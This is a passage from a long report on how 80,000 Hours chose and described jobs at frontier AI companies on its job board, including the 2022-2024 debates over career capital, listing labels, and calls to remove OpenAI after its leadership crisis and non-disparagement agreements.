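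Wiblin answered that 80,000 Hours considered the question complicated. The people it consults usually agree reasonably well, but on this they were "all across the map", and some whose judgement it trusted thought it insane *not* to take almost any job at a leading company. He had no strong view himself. He then defended the career-capital argument by saying that nobody could learn cutting-edge AI faster than at a place like OpenAI, and that one extra person makes a bigger proportional difference to safety than to capabilities.

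Mowshowitz disputed the proportions. Capabilities research in general is huge, but he estimated that perhaps 2,000 people were building the most advanced models. He also thought the companies hire everyone who is good enough, so a new recruit doesn't displace anyone.

To test this, Wiblin asked whether it would be a good trade for OpenAI to add one person to the team building GPT-5 and one equally able person to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI much more capable than people. He suspected that it would. Mowshowitz guessed that it would not, because OpenAI's safety researchers are part of a larger pool that cooperates, while its capabilities team is alone in the lead. He was unsure about the trade, but he thought the career plan was clearly worse. The trade adds a safety researcher at once, whereas under the plan the person may lose interest in safety, the company may not let them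 do meaningful safety work, and each extra researcher will matter less as the field grows.

By the method used on Expert 8's figures, an average member of Mowshowitz's group of 2,000 brings progress forward by about four and a half hours a year, which means 300 safety researchers together lose about 55 days of work. Someone could plausibly make up for that later, so his case rests more on his moral claim that people should not do serious harm now in the hope of doing good afterwards. He could accept someone who flies by private jet and pays to offset the carbon, but not someone who flies by private jet to get rich and promises to campaign for the climate once they are rich. He did not treat this as an absolute rule, and asked only that people get their experience outside the 2,000 most destructive jobs available, which he called a very small request.

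Wiblin said he had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry worked, and then used that knowledge at an advocacy group. He couldn't dismiss this approach out of hand. Mowshowitz could understand going undercover to film abuses, but not spending years making what one regards as torture more profitable. If Wiblin's information is right, a few people do carry out such a plan, but we don't know how many others intended to and stayed in the industry.

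Wiblin and Mowshowitz were closer to agreement on influence from within. Wiblin raised the argument that if everyone worried about AI refuses these jobs, only the unworried will remain, and he noted that OpenAI's staff had shown great power during the dispute between Sam Altman and the board. Mowshowitz replied that no animal advocate would join a factory farm to argue for slightly bigger cages. Wiblin thought AI was different because its dangers are uncertain and colleagues may still change their minds. But he agreed that people with minority views tend to put off speaking up until they no longer hold those views. Mowshowitz added that colleagues would have little reason to believe someone who called the work terribly dangerous but came in every day to do it, and that stock options give such a person a reason to change their mind.

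Mowshowitz and Wiblin still disagreed about career capital. Mowshowitz said people could learn a lot at almost any company building something with AI, while contributing "orders of magnitude less" to the danger. Wiblin would have expected them to learn considerably less there than at a frontier company. If Mowshowitz is right, most readers don't need to weigh the harm of a frontier job, because they can get nearly the same benefit elsewhere. Neither man offered evidence beyond his own judgement, and 80,000 Hours had not compared the later careers of people who took the two routes.

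## How the job board chose and presented company jobs, to early 2024

Hilton's review was long and contained many warnings, but someone browsing the job board could go from an OpenAI vacancy to OpenAI's own page without opening the review. That reader saw only what 80,000 Hours had put next to the vacancy. Critics therefore complained about the listings as well as the advice, and the first complaints predated the review.

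### Why a vacancy is on the board

In the board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for listing a job. The work may help solve one of the problems 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or the job may give someone the career capital to work on such a problem later. Many jobs meet both conditions. Staff expect career capital to be a main benefit of jobs they file under "Career development" and of junior jobs they file under a particular problem, such as AI.

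Staff find vacancies by regularly checking the websites of a list of organisations and taking suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They normally spend less than a minute on the details if they already know the employer and the type of job. They look for longer at anything unfamiliar, and sometimes ask someone who knows the field. Staff have revised the FAQ since 2022 and may have worked somewhat differently then, but they can't have spent very long on each job. The board carried 4,317 vacancies in 2022, which would take 72 hours to read at a minute each, not counting the ones staff rejected.

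OpenAI and Anthropic were familiar employers, so their vacancies probably got only a minute's review. That is long enough to see which team is hiring, but not to work out whether an engineering job would mainly speed up AI development, which even people who know the companies well find hard to judge.

In 2022 a line on the board said that some of the jobs address pressing problems directly, while others may build career capital for later. By May 2023 the line at the top of the board read "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career", which doesn't mention building career capital. That wording was still on 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, the board's front page, in August 2026.

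In the FAQ, 80,000 Hours also responds to readers who think a listed employer is doing harm. It repeats that it endorses the role, not the organisation, and says someone might still want to work for such an employer because the job itself may do good, teach skills that allow them to do much more good later, or let them make the organisation less harmful. It adds that large companies and governments are the most important players in several of the areas it cares about, and that many powerful organisations, perhaps most, do some harm or are at least somewhat controversial.

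But it thinks that taking a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good "almost never makes sense". It also says a job at a harmful employer should be significantly better than the person's other options, because working there might corrupt their values or signal support for what the employer does.

The first limit rules out few junior jobs at AI companies if Hilton was right that beginners do little harm. The second requires users to compare a job with their alternatives, which they can't do well without knowing why the job is on the board. Someone considering an engineering job at OpenAI in order to learn should compare it with a doctorate or a job at a start-up, while someone who wants to reduce the risk now should compare it with safety jobs elsewhere, and might well find those better.

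### Cale's poll

Yonatan Cale, who later questioned Hilton about engineers joining top AI companies, complained in late summer 2022 that users couldn't tell the two kinds of listing apart. He had always assumed the board was a list of high-impact jobs and had gone years without noticing the line about career capital. The people he asked about it were surprised too.

To check, he ran a Twitter poll for effective altruists. He told them that the board also listed jobs meant to build career capital, with no way to tell which was which, and asked whether they had known this and whether it was important. Of the roughly 140 people who voted, 55% had not known and thought it mattered. The other answers got about 15% each, so if they covered the remaining combinations, roughly 70% had not known.

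The poll is weak evidence about the board's users in general. People chose whether to vote, and those who were annoyed had more reason to. Cale's wording also suggested that something was wrong, and nobody checked whether the voters used the board. But effective altruists on Twitter probably know 80,000 Hours better than people who find it through a search engine, so the poll could understate the confusion. It does show that dozens of people in the organisation's core audience had misunderstood what the board was for and cared about it.

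Cale accepted that it might sometimes be fine to take a harmful job to do more good later. He objected to sending other people into one without telling them that this was the plan. His example was an engineer who has already built up career capital at an ordinary company and now wants to do something useful. She finds an AI company on the board, assumes 80,000 Hours thinks the work itself is valuable, and joins. But staff had listed the job as a place to learn, and she ends up doing harm with skills she already had.

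This is a serious problem for the career-capital argument. In Hilton's version, a non-safety job is worthwhile only if the person later moves to work that reduces the risk. Someone who thinks the job is already high-impact has no reason to prepare for that move by saving money, keeping in touch with people outside and setting a date to leave. Another forum member made a similar point, saying that the organisation's marketing could attract people who knew little about its ideas, and that they could go straight into career-capital jobs, mistake them for high-impact ones and then lose contact with the organisation.

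Cale also doubted that people would improve a harmful organisation from within. An employer's advert doesn't mention reforming the organisation, so a new recruit might help it do what it was already doing. Many of the board's users had no close connection to effective altruism, and he would not have chosen them to attempt reform.

Several people defended the board. One said that generalists could not be expected to evaluate hundreds of jobs in detail, and that anyone unable to judge a job might not do much good in it anyway. Cale replied that he knew many developers, some of them senior, who just wanted to work somewhere useful and expected 80,000 Hours to have done the analysis. His reply seems right for engineers, since an excellent software engineer may have no idea whether a particular AI company makes the world safer. Another defender, early in his career, was grateful for the career-capital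 listings and found them easy to spot because they were usually at famous organisations and had little to do with the top problems. That rule of thumb fails for frontier AI companies, which are famous and also closely tied to the top problem.

### Labels, and why staff resisted them

Niel Bowerman, who directed the job board, said it was not feasible to show how much staff had listed each job for career capital and how much for impact. Kush Kan, then the board's new product manager, explained that very few jobs clearly fit just one category. He said the jobs that staff consider most impactful are also excellent for career capital, and that an exceptional person can have a lot of impact even in a job that is mostly for learning. He conceded that 80,000 Hours had not communicated this very well.

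One reader suggested labelling each job as mainly for impact, mainly for career capital, or both, arguing that whoever adds a job to the board has a reason and should be able to state it. The *Opportunities Board* on effectivealtruism.org has a similar field for each job's "routes to impact". Its entry for an adviser at 80,000 Hours lists both direct impact and building career capital. So labels are feasible, but Kush has a point that many jobs would get both, in which case users would learn little from the label. Labels would have been most useful for jobs listed for only one reason, such as an engineering post that staff thought did no direct good.

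Staff may have had another motive. The head of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, had proposed splitting the board according to how strongly 80,000 Hours endorsed each employer. He reported that staff had told him they mainly wanted to protect their relationships with the organisations. An employer might well resent a label implying that its work does little good and that people should go there to learn and then leave. The board depends on employers' goodwill, so such resentment would be a real problem for it, though leaving the label out puts applicants at a disadvantage.

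Cale used the job board's public data to make his own version, which he presented in *A new view for 80k's job board (plus some features)* (2022). 80,000 Hours staff welcomed it. He also wanted a public place to comment on each job or employer, because critics could only message 80,000 Hours privately. Kush said that staff had already updated the FAQ. They also planned to mark the employers that 80,000 Hours recommended most, change the tagline, link to each organisation's page on the EA Forum and put a feedback form on the home page.

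By September 2023, the board had a filter for recommended employers and tags for career-development jobs, some of which were also labelled that way in their titles. Cale wrote that his criticism was "mostly resolved", because he could no longer mistake a career-development job for one that 80,000 Hours rated as high-impact. The head of EA Funds also said later that the changes had largely dealt with his own concerns. In August 2026, Cale added that he found the board misleading again.

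The new tags worked best for jobs outside the main problem areas, such as an engineering job at an ordinary technology firm. But if staff filed a job at an AI company under AI safety, users would naturally assume the job had to do with making AI safe.

### Remmelt's complaint about particular jobs

Remmelt Ellen, who disputed Hilton's review in February 2024, had first written to 80,000 Hours privately in May 2023. He had found vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety on the board, and thought some of them had very little to do with it. He gave four examples:

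| Company | Vacancy | Work described in the advert | What Remmelt or staff later reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | IT engineer, support | Looking after Macs, the local network and audio-visual equipment | IT support still on the board in February 2024 |
| OpenAI | Full-stack software engineer | Building and deploying powerful AI systems and products | Staff removed one such job, on the Human Data Team |
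| Anthropic | Technical product manager | Rapidly prototyping products to learn how models can help users | No removal reported |
| Anthropic | Prompt engineer and librarian | Testing and documenting good practice for customers' tasks | Staff removed it in February 2024 |

None of these is a safety role in the ordinary sense. The product manager and the prompt engineer would have helped Anthropic sell its models, and Hilton's review, published the next month, classed commercialisation as somewhat likely to be harmful. A prompt engineer would at least learn a lot about how models behave. Someone in IT support would get OpenAI on their CV and some useful contacts, but would learn mostly about Macs and networks.

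Remmelt also disliked the listing notes. Anthropic's described it as "an AI safety and research company", and OpenAI's mentioned its roles in alignment and safety. Neither mentioned that safety researchers had left OpenAI, or that the release of ChatGPT had pushed rivals to compete. He guessed, without data, that more than half of the board's users knew little about this history, but his worry doesn't depend on the exact share. The notes he quoted read more like company publicity than an adviser's assessment.

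Staff referred him to the survey of anonymous experts. He replied on 16 May that people would look at the vacancies without reading anything else on the website, and asked for a line in each listing telling them to do their own research. When the review came out in June, staff linked to it from the notes on leading AI companies, which partly met his request.

He posted the complaint on the EA Forum in February 2024. By then staff had removed the full-stack job, saying it now looked more focused on capabilities than the posting that first entered their system. He wrote that little else had changed. The board still listed product, prompt-engineering, IT and software jobs at the companies, and a button took users straight from the listing to the employer's page.

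### Hilton's defence and the second removal

Hilton replied the same day that even a non-safety job could be the best step for some readers. He called this "the core reason" for having such jobs on the board, and said that 80,000 Hours listed only those consistent with the considerations in his review.

This made clear that non-safety jobs were on the board deliberately, but it did not answer the complaint about what users knew. In the review, Hilton had qualified his conclusion with conditions about who should take such a job, but the board showed everyone the same vacancies whether or not they met those conditions.

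The job board's links to the conditions were missing when Remmelt wrote. Five days later Conor Barnes, who worked on the board, explained that staff had accidentally deleted them a few weeks earlier while changing its database. Nobody at 80,000 Hours had noticed until Remmelt complained. Barnes restored the links and removed the prompt engineer job, which staff had decided was "not above the current bar for inclusion".

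Hilton's assurance that every listing fitted the review looks too confident. Barnes did not say that the prompt engineer job was harmful, but it had stayed on the board until an outsider objected twice. The full-stack job points to a different weakness, because a single quick check won't catch changes made to an advert after staff have approved it.

Remmelt chose his examples because they looked bad, and he did not say how many company vacancies the board carried, so two removals are little evidence about the rest. They do show that staff sometimes agreed with him after looking again. His criticism of the listings does not depend on his wider claim that even safety research at these companies does net harm, since someone who thinks that research is excellent could still object to listing IT support under AI safety.

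Remmelt asked how many applicants had read the review before clicking through to a company, and neither Hilton nor Barnes gave a number. He also suggested linking to the review's advice on limiting the downsides directly above the button to the employer. The links Barnes had restored were in the notes about the companies, where users might not open them. Remmelt thanked Barnes for his openness, but said that staff kept saying they disagreed without engaging with his reasons.

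## The call to remove OpenAI from the job board, summer 2024

Barnes restored the missing links in February 2024, three months after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and lost the power struggle that followed. A second run of bad news began in May, much of it from OpenAI's own safety researchers, who held the kind of job that 80,000 Hours was most confident recommending.

### What happened at OpenAI

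On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would step down as chief executive and leave the board. The Associated Press reported that the directors had lost confidence in him after a review found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them (O'Brien, 2023). The staff rebelled, and Altman was back within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman and then said he regretted it, left the board along with several other directors.

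One of them, Helen Toner, publicly explained the decision six months later. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them false information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board over a research paper. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, says that an independent inquiry into the allegations never produced a written report, so outsiders cannot check her account against official findings.

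The second grievance was a broken promise about computing power. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to that. Managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One source said OpenAI never explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and nearly all of the pledged compute in the fourth.

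On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, ten months after making it. But it then disbanded the team, which would therefore not exist in the fourth year. Tech Brew, again citing the *New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, both resigned that month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports the company's explanation that it was bringing these researchers into its wider research arm. This explanation has some merit, since people who work beside a model's builders may find it easier to influence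 the model. But Holmes grants that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

In his parting message to OpenAI's staff, Leike said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them (Goldman, 2024). He did not tell them to leave, but others did. Kahn counted at least six more safety researchers who had left in the preceding months, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". By late August, Fortune (2024) listed eight people who had left after Leike and Sutskever, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

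The third grievance was a non-disparagement agreement, which explained why outsiders had heard so little of this earlier. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign it. According to the passage of her article quoted on Willison's blog, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

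Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and had never used it against anyone. Days later Vox obtained company documents which, according to Gizmodo, showed that he and other senior executives had signed off on the terms. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that the company had released a majority of them from the agreements, though anyone still bound could not safely say so.

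Not everyone who signed an agreement felt gagged by it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* includes statements by former employees about what they had agreed to. One remembered signing, but had assumed that OpenAI could not possibly sue over a true and reasonable remark, and had never thought the company might take back equity. Still, the agreements created a problem for anyone who advises on these jobs, because former employees know best what a safety job at OpenAI is like, and before May 2024 an adviser could not tell whether those who said nothing were content or afraid.

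### Raemon's case for delisting

On 3 July 2024, Raemon posted *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* on the EA Forum and LessWrong. He had not shown the post to 80,000 Hours first, because he found private discussion of such matters "more paralyzing than helpful". Remmelt, whose own complaint had begun with private emails fourteen months earlier, agreed from experience.

Raemon cited the compute promise, the non-disparagement agreements and Toner's account. He also cited several former employees, some of whom had spoken to him privately, who thought OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI. He concluded that effective altruist organisations should stop giving the company "free marketing and resources". He singled out 80,000 Hours because its board seemed to be the largest channel for talent, but he wanted other job boards and the career fair at the movement's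 conferences to drop OpenAI too. However, the movement's own *Opportunities Board* carried an OpenAI vacancy for an alignment researcher in 2026.

He accepted that some people should perhaps work at OpenAI. He thought that to do any good, they would need to get along with its leaders while keeping their own moral judgment, and to distinguish research that reduces existential risk from research that mostly improves next year's product. In the comments, he estimated that working there was worth discussing only for about the top 0.5% of effective altruists, and he doubted that those people found their jobs through a job board.

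This is why Raemon objected to the listings but asked only for an update to the career review. An article has room to explain how hard the job is and help readers work out whether they could do it. A listing reaches everybody who searches for AI safety, and most of them know little about the employer's internal politics. Raemon disagreed with the review but saw it as an attempt to lay out the considerations helpfully. He wanted it updated because its claim that OpenAI seemed inclined towards safety now looked false to him.

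Many jobs on the board need unusual judgement, and nobody proposes to delist them all. Raemon objected to OpenAI in particular because he thought the wrong hire there could do harm, whereas someone badly suited to a government department may just waste a few years. In his view, OpenAI was good at hiring able people and steering them into capabilities work, so someone who joined with good intentions and little experience could end up adding to the danger from AI.

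Two waves of safety researchers had now left OpenAI. He guessed that most of the first had signed agreements like those Piper described, so he gave their lack of criticism little weight. A later account suggests that silence was indeed a poor guide to the views of one of them, Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic. In the *New Yorker* investigation, which Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei recalls finding that a deal with Microsoft undercut the clause in OpenAI's charter he most wanted to keep. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

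Raemon wanted to leave OpenAI a way back into good standing but found it hard to describe one. He no longer trusted what the company said, so he looked for actions it would not take if it only wanted to look safe. An apology from Altman would not be enough. A new superalignment team would not be enough either, because OpenAI could do the minimum and still get credit for it. Raemon would reconsider if Altman really left. He would also be somewhat reassured if other senior leaders, or new board members, acknowledged the broken commitments, held Altman to account, and said what evidence would make them change their plans for building bigger models.

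The post is not entirely clear about the purpose of delisting. At one point Raemon wrote that people should collectively tell OpenAI to "knock it off" and apply pressure. But when Ben Millwood asked in the comments how much leverage they had, and whether anyone at OpenAI would worry about the board, Raemon agreed that they had almost none. He argued instead that effective altruists would think more clearly about OpenAI if they stopped treating it as an ally. That may be true, but a frank warning beside each vacancy might have the same effect. Raemon considered such a warning near the end of the post and rejected it for OpenAI, though he guessed it would suit Anthropic and DeepMind.

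Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, wanted people to stigmatise work on AGI to cut the industry's funding and supply of talent. He argued that this could not succeed while effective altruists "kinda sorta approve" of some of the jobs. Careful distinctions between roles would undermine that aim, and the same reasoning would justify removing Anthropic's and DeepMind's vacancies along with OpenAI's. Raemon's case is narrower because it depends on what OpenAI in particular had done.

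### Barnes's reply

Barnes, who by then ran the job board, answered in under two hours and conceded most of the facts. He agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. But he repeated the FAQ's position that the board does not endorse organisations, and said it listed some jobs at employers whose mission he disagreed with.

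He also said that 80,000 Hours had already cut back its OpenAI listings after the news stories about a month before. It now listed only information security and direct safety roles, which he called a small percentage of OpenAI's vacancies, and no longer listed roles that seemed "more tangentially safety-related".

That description makes the old policy sound stricter than it was. As Remmelt pointed out in the thread, Hilton had defended listing non-safety roles as recently as February, when the board still listed IT support at OpenAI. The change in mid-2024 was therefore larger than Barnes suggested, because 80,000 Hours had stopped directing people to OpenAI jobs whose main benefit was career capital.

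Barnes defended the two remaining kinds of job differently. On security, he argued that even a reckless company does not want competitors to steal its models, and that the world is better off if nobody steals them. This argument is strong because it relies on OpenAI's self-interest rather than its good intentions. However, security staff protect the company's commercial lead as well as public safety, which is a drawback if one thinks OpenAI should not be ahead. Raemon said he still weakly disagreed about these roles but would not argue further for removing them.

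Barnes said safety research roles could be very strong even if the people in them lacked political power and their work came second to capabilities work. A commenter called Rebecca replied that researchers who have to fight for chips may be unable to do even the basics of the job, and would struggle to build career capital because they would be learning office politics instead of research. The Superalignment team had faced a similar problem. It published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

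Raemon also worried that Barnes was taking OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams at face value. Habryka objected that pressure to sign the agreements had substantially harmed safety researchers at OpenAI, and that their silence had then hurt outsiders trying to assess the company.

### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has worked in effective altruism for many years, doubted that Barnes could list jobs without endorsing employers. He argued that 80,000 Hours is associated with careers that do good and more or less approves of many of the employers on its board, so readers will assume it approves of the rest. He sympathised with staff who felt they had already explained this, but he thought the misunderstanding was predictable and therefore partly their responsibility to fix.

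He proposed splitting the board in two. One section would hold jobs at organisations 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind, where a new employee could simply help the employer with its work. The other would hold any job that might do a lot of good, whoever the employer was. If 80,000 Hours wanted to keep only the broader list, he thought the list should have another name and its own website.

His best reason for the split is that people who believe in their employer will help wherever they can once they are hired. At most good organisations they should, but at a company that 80,000 Hours considers dangerous, a safety researcher who does this could spend a year improving the product. The researcher needs to know before starting which tasks to refuse, and wouldn't learn that from a single undifferentiated list.

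Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, initially took the opposite view. He disliked the idea of protecting unsophisticated readers by leaving out jobs that were awkward to be associated with. He preferred that 80,000 Hours recommend the jobs it honestly thought best and criticize employers harshly where the criticism was true, even warning applicants that they might be miserable in a job and might do serious harm in it.

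Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its central task if it cannot publish a bad rating. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, a celebrated donor to effective altruism until FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed in 2022. Habryka wrote that many people had taken the movement's praise of Bankman-Fried seriously, and that this had caused enormous harm.

One weakness in the board's design is that it publishes only favourable judgements. The harshest thing it can do is leave an employer out, and users cannot tell whether staff rejected a missing company or never looked at it. The board also depends on employers' goodwill, somewhat as credit rating agencies depend on fees from the firms they rate. It could publish something like a bad rating only in a written warning.

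Cotton-Barratt worried that if 80,000 Hours bluntly told applicants to treat a company as hostile, the company might become suspicious of anyone who came through 80,000 Hours, which would give applicants a reason to hide the connection. He favoured some public courtesy, which he thought stops small quarrels from growing. Habryka answered that one should give an honest opinion and accept any retaliation, and that keeping quiet to avoid it meant giving in to an unjustified threat.

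Cotton-Barratt and Habryka then each tried to write the warning. Cotton-Barratt's draft mentioned that departing staff had doubted OpenAI's safety, that its safety teams had not received promised resources, and that it had put improper pressure on people who left. Habryka wanted to open with the harm OpenAI was doing and compared working there to working at a tobacco company in the hope of making its products less deadly. Cotton-Barratt could not accept the claim about harm as worded, so he rewrote the opening to say that it was not obviously good to help OpenAI with its mission, but he kept the tobacco comparison. Habryka still disagreed but called the result defensible. Both men would have told applicants about the broken promise and the pressure on leavers, and within two days they had agreed on most of the paragraph despite their different views of OpenAI.

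Jeff Kaufman defended Barnes. He saw no contradiction in listing jobs at an organisation that does great harm overall, because the right person in the right role there may still do a great deal of good. He also thought "endorsement" was too strong a word, even for the role itself. In his view, a job belongs on the board if it might be among the best opportunities for the right person, under some set of values and beliefs that staff find plausible.

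That is a low bar, and users could hardly guess it from a board that called its jobs handpicked. Kaufman recognised that his view depended on who used the board. If many users were newcomers who skipped disclaimers and assumed every listed job would have impact, he would split the board too, hiding the jobs that need careful thought behind a button. 80,000 Hours says it aims to reach people well beyond effective altruism, which suggests that newcomers are common.

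Kaufman and Elizabeth, another forum member, also argued over whether a company's treatment of staff should be enough to keep it off the job board. She thought no job board should list a company that had held already-earned pay hostage, especially without saying so. He compared working there to badly paid government jobs and doctorates under powerful supervisors, which can be worth taking despite serious drawbacks. Elizabeth replied that applicants can see a low salary before they accept, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms, so nobody could rely on it to keep any deal. Her argument is stronger, because safety researchers depend on informal promises about computing power and freedom to publish as well as on pay. But it supports a prominent warning more clearly than a ban, since by July anyone who read the warning would at least know what they were risking.

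Much of this dispute was about whether users took a listing as some endorsement of the employer, which 80,000 Hours could have checked by asking them on the board itself. Cotton-Barratt said he would think better of the existing board if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users saw listings that way, but nobody produced one. Cale's 2022 poll had asked about a different confusion, between jobs listed for impact and jobs listed for career capital, which did not arise for alignment jobs that Barnes considered valuable in themselves.

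### Who needs a job board to find OpenAI

Elizabeth was willing to suppose that certain people could do useful safety work at OpenAI, but she asked why any of them would need 80,000 Hours to tell them about jobs at the most publicised AI company in the world. She argued that learning of OpenAI's safety jobs only from the job board was itself a sign that a person would not contribute much.

The listing might still affect Bob, who knows all about OpenAI and can't decide whether to apply. Elizabeth thought it would sway him mainly by lending the job some of 80,000 Hours' reputation. She did not think a disclaimer could prevent this and suspected it might strengthen the effect, since Bob could reason that a job must be exceptional if 80,000 Hours lists it despite the warning. She asked Barnes to describe a person who would do good work in one of these roles and would get there only because of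 the posting. He did not answer that question in the thread.

A listing could still draw applicants who already know of OpenAI. They may not know that one of its teams is hiring, and a researcher browsing the board for jobs elsewhere may find an opening they would never have looked for. A strong candidate may also underrate themselves until they see the vacancy. But these effects should be weakest for a famous employer. 80,000 Hours' count of people placed through the board in 2024 does not show how many went to OpenAI or would have applied there anyway.

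Kaufman eventually conceded most of Elizabeth's point. He was not convinced that listing OpenAI's safety jobs would change anybody's plans for the better, and he would not have objected if 80,000 Hours dropped them. He also saw little harm in keeping them, because the listing would change little if the right people already knew about the jobs. That reasoning holds for people like Alice but overlooks people like Bob. A listing that persuades only hesitant people mainly affects those with doubts, and some of them are right to have doubts.

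In the separate discussion under the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, one commenter was astonished that 80,000 Hours would send people to OpenAI without warning them how it treated its staff. Another replied that very few people could both get hired there as safety researchers and be unaware of the recent events. If so, few candidates need the warning, but people that well informed hardly need the listing either. The listing is useful only to capable candidates who are too out of touch to have heard of the job, and they are the ones who most need the warning.

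Linda Linsefors, who organises AI safety communities, believed that there were many such readers. She argued on LessWrong that the movement grows so quickly that most of its members are new at any given time, and that newcomers trust 80,000 Hours because it has been around for a long time. She was considering telling people not to trust its advice until it put warning labels on these jobs. Others in the discussion regretted the threat, which they thought would make staff defensive.

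Security may be an exception. In a footnote, Elizabeth left information security jobs out of her question because people with those skills might not think of applying to OpenAI. An alignment researcher has almost certainly considered the company, but the listing could be new information to somebody who protects a bank's payment systems and may never have thought of an AI company as an employer, or of model theft as a serious global danger. On Barnes's argument about theft, the work is also valuable whether or not OpenAI's leaders care about safety. Elizabeth's test therefore favours security over alignment jobs, though 80,000 Hours kept listing both.

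### Three versions of the listing note

80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on the job board but rewrote the listing note twice in about five weeks. On 4 July, Peter Barnett, a commenter, copied the existing note into the thread and called its tone too positive. Barnes admitted that staff had put it up "while 'everything was happening'" and that he had neglected to change it. He announced a new version the next day and another on 8 August.

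| Subject | Before July | 5 July | 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | "a leading AI research and product company" | Unchanged | "a frontier AI research and product company" |
| Its safety work | "teams working on alignment, policy, and security" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The jobs listed | Nothing | "We recommend specific positions" that "may be high impact" | "We post specific opportunities" that "may be high impact" |
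| Its other jobs | Nothing | "We do not necessarily recommend working at other jobs" | The same, with "positions" for "jobs" |
| What the career review offers | "considerations around working at a leading AI company" | Unchanged | "concerns about doing harm by working at a frontier AI company" |
| Recent events | "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work" | Nothing | "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices" |

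In the July version, 80,000 Hours conceded that its favourable view of one job could lead readers to view the whole employer favourably. Barnett had suggested almost exactly the two new sentences, but his second sentence singled out jobs that increase AI capabilities as ones 80,000 Hours would not recommend, and staff left that part out. The phrase "do not necessarily recommend" could apply to any job, and it is mild for an organisation that had described broadly advancing capabilities as probably harmful in its career review.

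In the same revision, staff removed the line about news stories without replacing it. Barnett had complained that the line was misleading because it could as easily have referred to good news. For the next month, while the argument about OpenAI's conduct continued, the note did not mention that anything had gone wrong at the company. Raemon called the revised note an improvement but "pretty insufficient", and offered wording that told applicants to judge for themselves whether a role did more good than harm. On 24 July, Linsefors wrote that she could not find the disclaimer at all.

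In August staff adopted Raemon's suggested word "frontier", which he preferred because it describes what the company makes, while "leading" sounds like praise. They did not adopt his advice to applicants. They went further than his draft, which kept "recommend", by changing that word to "post". This weakened the endorsement even of the selected jobs, though the note still called them potentially high impact. Barnes had also said in July that he expected them to be good opportunities for important work.

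The new description of the career review was probably the most useful change. It replaced "considerations", which could have meant salary or living costs, with "concerns about doing harm", which is the reason to hesitate. Barnes said staff had made the same change for Anthropic and DeepMind, so 80,000 Hours was conceding that the danger applied to frontier AI companies in general.

The last sentence, which linked to a Washington Post article, was the only one about OpenAI's own misconduct. Barnes explained that it was unclear whether the company had really cancelled the non-disparagement agreements, and that users would want to know there was something to look into. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, welcomed the update but thought the Post article was the wrong one to link, because it dealt with clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. He said he would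 first warn a friend who wanted to join OpenAI that the company had been willing to threaten millions of dollars of stock that staff had already earned.

"HR practices" is a strangely vague name for that threat. The note also left out the compute promise and the resignations, which bear most directly on whether someone in a listed safety job could do it properly. Barnes wanted the text short enough that people would notice it and then follow the links. He was probably right about length, but Cotton-Barratt had covered the resignations, the missing resources and the pressure on leavers in four sentences, one fewer than the August note. 80,000 Hours had added its concerns about OpenAI's safety record to the job board itself by March 2026.

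## Whether 80,000 Hours relied on OpenAI's own safety claims, July 2024

In both notes it wrote that summer, 80,000 Hours told users that the OpenAI jobs it had picked might be high impact. To pick them, staff had to distinguish real safety jobs from jobs that only sounded like safety work, and outsiders get most of their information about OpenAI jobs from OpenAI. In the comments under his own post, Raemon asked Barnes how he could tell the difference, using a vacancy open at the time as an example.

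### The Alignment Science vacancy

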